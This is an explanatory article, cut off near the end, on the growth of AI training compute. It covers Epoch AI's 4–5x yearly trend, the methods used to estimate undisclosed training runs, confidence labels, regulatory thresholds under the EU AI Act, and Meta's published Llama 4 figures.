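# The Largest AI Training Runs of 2024–2026 and the 4–5x Yearly Growth Trend in Training Compute

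## Training compute and the 4–5x growth trend

A large language model such as GPT-4, Claude or Gemini is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run sets those numbers. A cluster of specialised chips feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps for weeks or months. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP in the run that produced it, excluding the developer's experiments and failed attempts.

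Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4. This total is different from the speed of a chip or cluster, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A single chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4.

Developers train these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through a vast body of text, often with images and other data, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the field's many other techniques as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers measure pretraining by the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts text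 better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that they can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

Everything after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things, during the RL stage.

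Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through, called active parameters, can be a small fraction of the total, so a model's total size does not determine how much compute its training takes. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, therefore counts only the active blocks.

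Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", also complicates the count. The student can need little compute because the teacher's run has already done the most compute-intensive work. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. Estimates usually count only the student's own run, so a strong distilled model can look surprisingly small on a chart of training compute.

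### Compute as a guide to capability

People outside the companies follow training compute because it has been a good guide to a model's capabilities. In 2024, Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. Better software also lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, and Epoch AI has used its capabilities index to separate these software gains from gains due to more compute.

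Regulators also like compute as a measure because developers allocate most of it before a run begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure means roughly the same thing at every company. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute thresholds in law, argues that larger runs yield more capable models, which carry more risk because abilities such as automated hacking have harmful uses as well as good ones. The European Union's AI Act adds requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30 publicly announced models that Epoch AI believed to be over that threshold.

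The link between compute and capability has weakened since legislators drafted that Act. At the time, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a better model. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind compared GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model probably made by adding RL-based "reasoning" training to the same base. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest tier of the MATH benchmark. The extra training likely used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from o1 working longer on each answer, but they judged that using the same compute for more pretraining would have barely moved the scores. Total training compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine closely than for ranking them.

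### The May 2024 study

A May 2024 analysis by Epoch AI measured how fast training compute was growing, using estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in its previous analysis two years earlier. A model counted as notable if it had a paper with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance, or significant use in a product. Frontier models were a narrower group, those among the ten largest by training compute when released. The compute needed to qualify as a frontier model therefore rises as larger models are released.

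For each group, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. A straight line here means that compute grows by a constant factor each year, and the slope gives that factor. To see how much the result depended on which models were included, they used the bootstrap, resampling the data at random many times and refitting the line each time.

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Interval |
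|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Frontier models, recent | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models, recent | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8–6.1x |
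| Meta AI's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8–10.1x |

The intervals are 90% intervals, although those for the recent language models and for Meta are labeled 90% in the article's text and 80% in its summary table.

The frontier has two rates because its growth slowed. A single line through the whole period gives 5.3x a year, but a line with a bend around 2018 fits much better and gives 4.2x a year after the bend. One plausible explanation from Epoch AI is that early experiments were small relative to existing hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it, but past about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to get. Epoch AI's researchers were not confident in this explanation, and they found that the date of the bend was sensitive to how they fitted the line.

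Growth in the training compute of language models slowed similarly, but for a different reason. Language models started far below the largest AI systems of the day, and their compute grew more than 9x a year until they became the largest systems, around the time of GPT-3 in mid-2020. A field can grow that fast only while it is catching up. Since mid-2020, the training compute of the top ten language models has grown about 5.0x a year. A version of the fit that allows a sudden jump in 2020 gives 6.7x, and the researchers accepted that growth of up to 7x was consistent with their evidence.

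### AlphaGo and the choice of sample

The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems from 2017. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data, which makes them poor examples of modern machine learning. They also used so much compute for their time that they made earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower. Including them lowers the recent frontier rate to 3.3x, with an interval of 2.8–4.1x.

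This sensitivity to two old game-playing programs is less worrying than it sounds. The study's appendix also fits a line that can jump as well as bend, which gives about 4.4x even with AlphaGo included and matches the data slightly better. The compute estimates for the two programs have also changed. A later table from Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20, both well below the 6.6 × 10^21 listed for GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system. On those numbers neither program is an outlier, and including them should hardly matter.

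The estimated growth rate depends on how "frontier" is defined. Changing the cut-off from the top ten models to anything between the top five and the top twenty keeps the rate since 2010 between about 5.2x and 5.4x a year. But the definition Epoch AI used in 2022, which picked out models well above the average compute of their period, gives only 3.7x a year on the same data.

The "4–5x" range is a judgement based on several similar estimates. Estimated yearly growth is between 4.1x and 5.3x for notable models, the recent frontier, recent top language models and two of the three companies. The researchers recommended 4–5x as a baseline for future growth, before accounting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the samples overlap. GPT-4, for instance, is included in the notable models, the frontier,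 the top language models and OpenAI's own series.

### The test on GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI then checked whether the rate could have predicted the training compute of the largest models of the day, GPT-4 (March 2023) and Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023). It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in late May 2020 after a training run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Predicted at 4x a year | Predicted at 5x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
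|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the two predictions. They imply that training compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a little over 4x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

This is more a consistency check than a forecast, because the researchers derived the 4–5x rate from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They also repeated the test using only models released before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. A forecaster applying those two rates in 2020 would have predicted between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Gemini Ultra. The actual values fall within these ranges, but the top of the Gemini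 Ultra range is about fifteen times the bottom.

The target figures are also uncertain. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, and Epoch AI bases its estimate on secondhand reports of the run's length and hardware. Epoch gives GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, a category with a stated 90% interval of a factor of about 31 in either direction.

### The figure in 2026

The estimate has changed little since the 2024 study. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives the interval elsewhere as 4–6x. The new figure describes the five largest language models at each date, so the closest comparison in the 2024 study is the growth rate for the ten largest since mid-2020, which was also 5.0x a year but had a wider interval.

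The dashboard also puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At 5x a year, that would take 5.7 years, or from the start of 2020 to the second half of 2025. This suggests that the fit includes few or no models from 2026, regardless of the date at the top of the page.

Epoch AI's refit for all notable models, with data to September 2025, gives growth of 4.4x a year in its headline and 4.7x (interval 4.3–5.2x) in its results table. Both are slightly above the 2024 estimate of 4.1x. Figures from different years should be compared with caution, because the inclusion criteria have changed along with the data. The current rules, set out in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, raise the citation threshold to 5,000 and admit any model that cost more than $1 million to train or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. The cost criterion will tend to favour large models.

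### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Training compute is the product of how many chips a developer uses, how long they run, and how many operations each performs per second. A developer who wants five times the compute can stretch any of these. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each, for the top ten models by compute from 2018 onwards:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of the total |
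|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | about 27% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms because the three factors multiply. Their product is about 3.6x, less than the 4.2x growth in directly measured compute in the same analysis. Epoch AI attributes the difference to incomplete records, since developers may disclose the number of chips for one model and the training duration for another. For models with all three values, the product grows at 4.3x, in line with the direct measurement.

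A fourth factor is utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a run achieves. It rose by perhaps 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had usable figures, so the analysis leaves it out. Among the top five models, the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth.

These sources of growth differ in how long they can continue. Each hardware generation brings faster chips. Adding more chips costs money, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5x a year. Run length has a practical limit of about nine months, beyond which a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Epoch AI found that run length has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. If it stopped growing while chip speed kept improving 1.41x a year, developers would have to expand their clusters by about 3x a year, up from 1.69x, to keep total training compute growing 4.2x a year.

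### Extrapolating the trend

Projecting the trend takes one line:

C(t) = C0 × g^t

C0 is the starting model's training compute, g is the yearly growth factor, and t is the number of years since that model's release. With GPT-3 as the starting model, g = 4 and t = 2.8, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023. The study rounds this down to 1 × 10^25 FLOP as its low-end prediction for GPT-4.

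Because g is raised to a power, small differences in its value lead to increasingly large differences in estimated compute over time. The table shows three years of growth from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The 3.3x row uses the frontier rate with AlphaGo included, and the 6x row uses the top of the current interval.

| Growth per year (g) | After one year | After three years | Projected run, December 2026 |
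|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | 3.3-fold | 36-fold | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 4x | 4-fold | 64-fold | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 5x | 5-fold | 125-fold | 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 6x | 6-fold | 216-fold | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP |

After one year, growth at 5x yields 25% more compute than growth at 4x, a difference too small to detect when the compute estimates themselves may be off by a factor of three or more. After three years, the difference is almost a factor of two, but a developer growing at 4x per year reaches 125 times its starting compute less than six months after one growing at 5x. A single late or early release can therefore make the trend appear to break when it has not.

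The choice of starting model also affects the projections, but its effect does not compound. If the true figure for Gemini Ultra were twice Epoch AI's estimate, every projection in the table would double. Starting from GPT-4 instead gives about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP for December 2026 at 4x yearly growth and 8 × 10^27 at 5x, somewhat above the projections from Gemini Ultra. Both models were the largest known at the time, whereas the growth rates describe the top five or top ten. Using those rates to predict the next record run assumes that the record grows as fast as the group, but records come in jumps, sometimes more than a year apart.

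## How training compute is estimated when developers do not disclose it

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their largest models, so most of the recent points behind the 4–5x trend are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, and only the one for Inflection-2 is based on a total that the developer, Inflection AI, announced. Epoch AI estimated the others from the model's size and training data, from the chips and the length of the run, from the cost of training or, when none of these was available, from the model's performance.

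### Counting the operations

If a developer has published the size of a language model and the amount of text it trained on, one multiplication gives the compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated text each time the model trains on it.

The 6 is the number of FLOP per active parameter that training takes to process each token. The forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, takes 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and makes two calculations for each. The first is how the error depends on the layer's weights, which the training process uses to adjust them. The second is how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculations for the layer before it. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass,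 so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the same number from matrix multiplication. Passing T tokens through a layer with P inputs and M outputs takes 2TPM operations, and each of the two gradients computed in the backward pass takes another 2TPM. The layer has PM parameters, so the total of 6TPM is six operations per parameter per token.

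OpenAI did this calculation for GPT-3 in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model:

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

The formula leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. The number of comparisons depends on the context length, not the number of parameters. OpenAI ignored this part for GPT-3 because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute for models of that kind. For a standard design, How To Scale Your Model estimates the extra compute as L/(8W) of the rest, where L is the context length in tokens and W is the model's width, or how many numbers represent each token. A model with a width of 8,192 needs an eighth more compute than the formula gives when it trains on passages of 8,192 tokens, and twice the formula's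 figure when the passages are about 65,000 tokens long. Developers usually train on long passages for only a small part of a run, so the error is small for most models.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of N matters far more. *MAI-1*, a reference page on Microsoft's models, lists 35 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1, and 30 trillion tokens for the pretraining of its base model. With active parameters, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that pretraining. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 29 times too high. The active-parameter rule is still standard, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it to compare open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, whose 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens give 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

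Epoch AI prefers this method when the inputs are available, because it doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran. The inputs are unavailable for most closed models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not normally publish N or D for their flagship models.

### Chips, time and utilisation

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed per chip × utilisation

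The table shows this calculation for two OpenAI models. The GPT-3 inputs come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), and the GPT-4 inputs come from *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an article by the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis. The V100 and A100 are successive generations of Nvidia chips.

| Input | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
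|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 V100s | about 20,000 A100s |
| Length of run | 14.8 days (1.28 million seconds) | 90–100 days (7.8–8.6 million seconds) |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 3.14 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 19.7% | 40–44% |
| Training compute | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP |

For GPT-3 the answer matches the operation count almost exactly, but the two figures may not be independent. Patterson and colleagues write that OpenAI measured the chips' speed and the total FLOP, but they do not list the length of the run among those measurements, so they may have calculated the 14.8 days from the total.

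The utilisation figures also have different origins. GPT-3's is a measured speed of 24.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s divided by the peak speed, while GPT-4's is calculated from the other numbers in the column.

Outsiders usually have to assume a value for utilisation, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. Applying that range to GPT-3's chip count and training time gives 4.8 × 10^23 to 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times the true total because OpenAI's utilisation in 2020 was low by later standards. The same range gives 1.5 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. That range is fairly narrow, but it assumes that the reported chip count and training time are correct.

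Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because hardware fails. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each network link in a cluster of 100,000 H100s (the generation after the A100) lasted five years on average, the first failure on a new cluster would come after about 26 minutes. Operators keep spare servers running to replace those that fail, which makes the cluster larger without adding to the training compute. Chips may also repeat part of the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory. Analysts normally exclude this repeated work from utilisation, which keeps hardware estimates comparable with 6 × N × D.

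Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* applied both methods to a few models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, and the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. For a closed model, a wrong input is a larger risk than the difference between methods. For example, an estimate might use the chip count for a whole data centre when the run used half of it.

### Working back from the cost

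Sometimes a company or its chief executive mentions only what a model cost. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of one chip gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to training compute. For example, if a run cost $30 million and an H100 costs $3 an hour, the run used 10 million chip-hours, or 3.6 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, that is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

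The right hourly price depends on who owned the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared public cloud prices with the cost of owning the hardware, spread over its useful life. Training cost estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average. If the $30 million in the example were the cost of using chips the developer owned, a more accurate price might be $1.50 an hour, which would double the compute estimate to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

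"Cost" can mean very different things. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the hardware and energy used by the final run at $40 million, but the price of buying that hardware at $800 million. A development budget also covers salaries and experiments. In the four projects they studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, and they estimate that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. If staff took up 40% of the budget and the project used twice the final run's compute, only about 30% of the budget would have gone to the final run.

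They judge their cost estimates accurate to within a factor of three to four for models trained on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, and a factor of five for models trained on Google's in-house TPUs. These margins apply when cost is calculated from known training details. Working back from a vague public remark about cost can hardly be more accurate.

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a French model, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train by combining its known training cost with the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, which gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The list shows a single figure of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

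### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses nothing useful about a model's size, hardware or cost, the model's public benchmark scores still give some indication of its training compute. For models whose compute is known, Epoch AI collected scores on tests such as GPQA and MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. It then fitted a separate curve for each benchmark, relating score to compute.

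The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts flat, rises and levels off as scores approach the maximum. In its simplest form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. After fitting k and m, the researchers estimate an undisclosed model's compute by finding the x that corresponds to its score. They do this for every available benchmark and take the median of the estimates.

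The median matters because the curve is nearly useless at its ends. One percentage point of score shifts x about ten times as far between 97% and 98% as it does around 50%, so a small error in the score there becomes a large error in compute.

Newer models reach a given score with less compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply them to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was released after the models it had estimated this way, because further efficiency gains would have made the estimate too high.

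To measure the error, the researchers ran a leave-one-out test. They removed a model whose compute they knew, refitted the curves, and estimated the model's compute from its scores alone. In one version, they removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Held out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1x too high |
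| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1x too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2x too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0, which is surprisingly good for a method that uses no information about the training run. The largest error is for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model designed to need little training compute. The method cannot distinguish an efficient model from a large run, so it overestimates compute for models that are more efficient than the reference models.

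The test also covers only models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, none above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI used the method for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose training techniques are secret and may be more efficient. The error for those models could be larger than 2.2, and the estimates would more likely be too high than too low.

Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1. OpenAI probably used little extra training compute to raise o1's scores far above GPT-4o's, but on a curve fitted to older models, the whole gain would appear to come from a larger training run. Most flagship models since early 2025 are reasoning models, so the method no longer applies to the models people most want to know about.

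When even benchmarks were missing, Epoch AI made a rougher comparison. It estimated that the video generators Sora and Veo 2 each took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, because users preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less, and because OpenAI and Google had the chips for larger runs.

Epoch AI warns against using compute estimates made from benchmark scores to study how those scores depend on compute, since the estimates are already based on that relationship.

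### Confidence labels

Epoch AI's database attaches one of three labels to each model, and according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* they have stood for 90% intervals since June 2024. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, gives the definitions:

| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x either way | a technical paper giving the number of chips and days |
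| Likely | within 10x | a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, the size of a known data centre |
| Speculative | within 31x | a best guess, for example from models with similar abilities |

These intervals are wide compared with the trend. At 4.5x a year, a factor of 3 is about nine months of growth and a factor of 31 is more than two years. A model with a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP could have used anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the estimate alone cannot show whether the model is ahead of the trend or behind it.

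Epoch AI's researchers assign the confidence labels by judging how uncertain the inputs are, and they do not calculate the intervals statistically. Each label covers the model's parameter count and training dataset size as well as its compute, and reflects the least certain of the recorded values. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a low-confidence label because the size of its dataset is uncertain.

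The mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels, rating nine of its 33 models high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative models have no numerical estimate, only an argument that they probably exceeded the threshold.

These labels do not correspond one for one with the database's. GPT-4's estimate is classed as speculative in the database's manual but low-precision on the list. High-precision estimates can also be less certain than the label suggests. They include the estimate for Grok-3, which relies partly on public statements by xAI and Elon Musk, and the one for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI made while Meta was still training the model.

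The labels also do not protect against shared errors. If Epoch AI assumes 40% utilisation for ten models and the actual figure is 30%, all ten estimates are a third too high, and averaging them does not reduce the error.

### Number formats and low utilisation

Even someone with complete records of a run would have to decide how to count operations performed in different number formats. Chips can store numbers in formats such as BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, and FP8, which uses 8. Shorter formats allow faster arithmetic but are less precise. Patel and Nishball give a cluster of 100,000 H100s a peak of 99 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 198 × 10^18 in FP8, with utilisation reaching 40% and 35% respectively. At those rates, the cluster could perform 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit formats or 6.0 × 10^26 in FP8 over 100 days.

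Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP in either number format. Operation counting gives the same total for both, because the model needs the same multiplications regardless of the length of the numbers. A hardware estimate depends on the format, and guessing the wrong one makes the estimate off by a factor of about 1.75 in this example.

Comparisons between data centres and past runs also depend on the numerical precision assumed. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month. Lee used 16-bit speeds throughout to match GPT-4's training. Using 8-bit speeds would have given a considerably higher number.

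Reinforcement learning makes utilisation harder to guess, because the model has to generate attempts at a task, one token at a time, before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 6 for training on it, but the chips spend much of the generation time fetching data from memory. How To Scale Your Model notes that arithmetic speed is never the limit on attention during generation.

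The 30–50% utilisation range describes ordinary training runs, and applying it to RL can greatly inflate an estimate. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days perform 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation but only 2.6 × 10^24 at 10%. Counting operations avoids this problem in principle, but it requires knowing how many tokens the model generated and what share of them it trained on, and developers seldom publish either figure.

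### What belongs in the total

Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training compute but leaves out supporting work such as generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, also left out synthetic data. The European Union's AI Act includes it. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, counts compute for everything meant to improve a model before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A model trained on synthetic data can therefore have a higher total under the European rule than under the other two.

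For most models the difference is probably modest. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget.

Distillation can shift the total much further. The usual count includes only the student's training, but a full account would add the teacher's training and the compute used to run the teacher to produce the outputs that the student imitates. Suppose the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student. For each token, training the student takes 6 FLOP per student parameter, while the teacher's forward pass takes 2 × 10 = 20 FLOP per student parameter. Running the teacher therefore takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, before counting the teacher's own training.

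There is a reasonable case for leaving out the teacher model's training compute. A developer may use one teacher for many students, so adding the teacher's full compute to each student's total would count the same run repeatedly.

Whether to count post-training compute has been more contentious. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count only pretraining. They argue that the known laws linking compute to performance describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that if fine-tuning counted, developers would have to remeasure a model every time someone fine-tuned it.

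Reasoning training has weakened the argument that post-training uses too little compute to count. The RL that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon make up most of the training compute for frontier models. An estimate that omits it would miss much of the difference between recent models and earlier ones.

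Developers also build new models on old ones. Suppose a company pretrained a base model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a year later trains it further with another 1 × 10^25. Under Epoch AI's rules, the new model's total includes the base and is therefore 5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the new run used only a fifth of that. The total is the better guide to what the model can do, while the compute for the new run better reflects how much computing the company needed that year. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a release has a new base, and in this example that uncertainty alone could change an estimate fivefold.

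Epoch AI leaves experiments and abandoned runs out of the total partly for a practical reason: developers seldom report them.

### What developers disclose, and to whom

The EU's AI Act requires developers to calculate training compute but not to publish it. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training and the length of the run. The AI Office, which enforces the Act for the European Commission, can request this documentation. Open-source models are exempt unless they are classed as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission. The required public summary describes the training data and need not include the compute.

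The US executive order required developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold some state laws still use. Those notifications were not public either.

Developers vary widely in what they voluntarily publish. Most release each model with a model card or system card that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. The cards for the leading closed models generally omit parameter counts, training tokens and chip-hours. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of AI companies, found that training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about.

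Some developers publish enough for anyone to do the calculation. Meta has given token counts and chip-hours for its Llama models, and Microsoft has released the figures for MAI-Thinking-1 used above. In December 2026, Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its 2026 models but not a figure for each.

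## Llama 4 and Meta's published figures

For its Llama models, Meta published training figures that outsiders usually have to guess. Llama is a family of open-weight language models, meaning anyone can download the trained weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth.

The Llama 4 parameter counts below come from Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The token counts for Scout and Maverick come from Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. The last column is 6 × active parameters × tokens.

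| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | more than 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |

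Epoch AI lists the same totals for Llama 3.1 405B and Behemoth. Meta also used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as its planning figure for Llama 3.1 405B. It trained small models at several fixed compute budgets, found the best model size for each, and extrapolated to the planned budget. This gave an optimum of about 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Near that optimum, performance hardly depends on the exact split between model size and data, so Meta lost little performance by training a slightly larger model on slightly less text.

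The compute estimate for Behemoth is less certain. Meta gives "more than 30 trillion tokens" as the size of the overall Llama 4 data mixture, but Maverick trained on 22 trillion tokens and Scout on 40 trillion. If Behemoth trained on as many tokens as Maverick, its compute was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Llama 3.1 405B's. With Scout's token count, it was 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Checking the totals against chip-hours

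Meta also published the chip time for three of the four models, so their operation counts can be checked against it, which is impossible for most frontier models. Dividing the operation count by the chip-seconds gives each chip's average speed, and dividing that by the chip's peak speed gives the utilisation. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 × 10^12 in the 8-bit format FP8.

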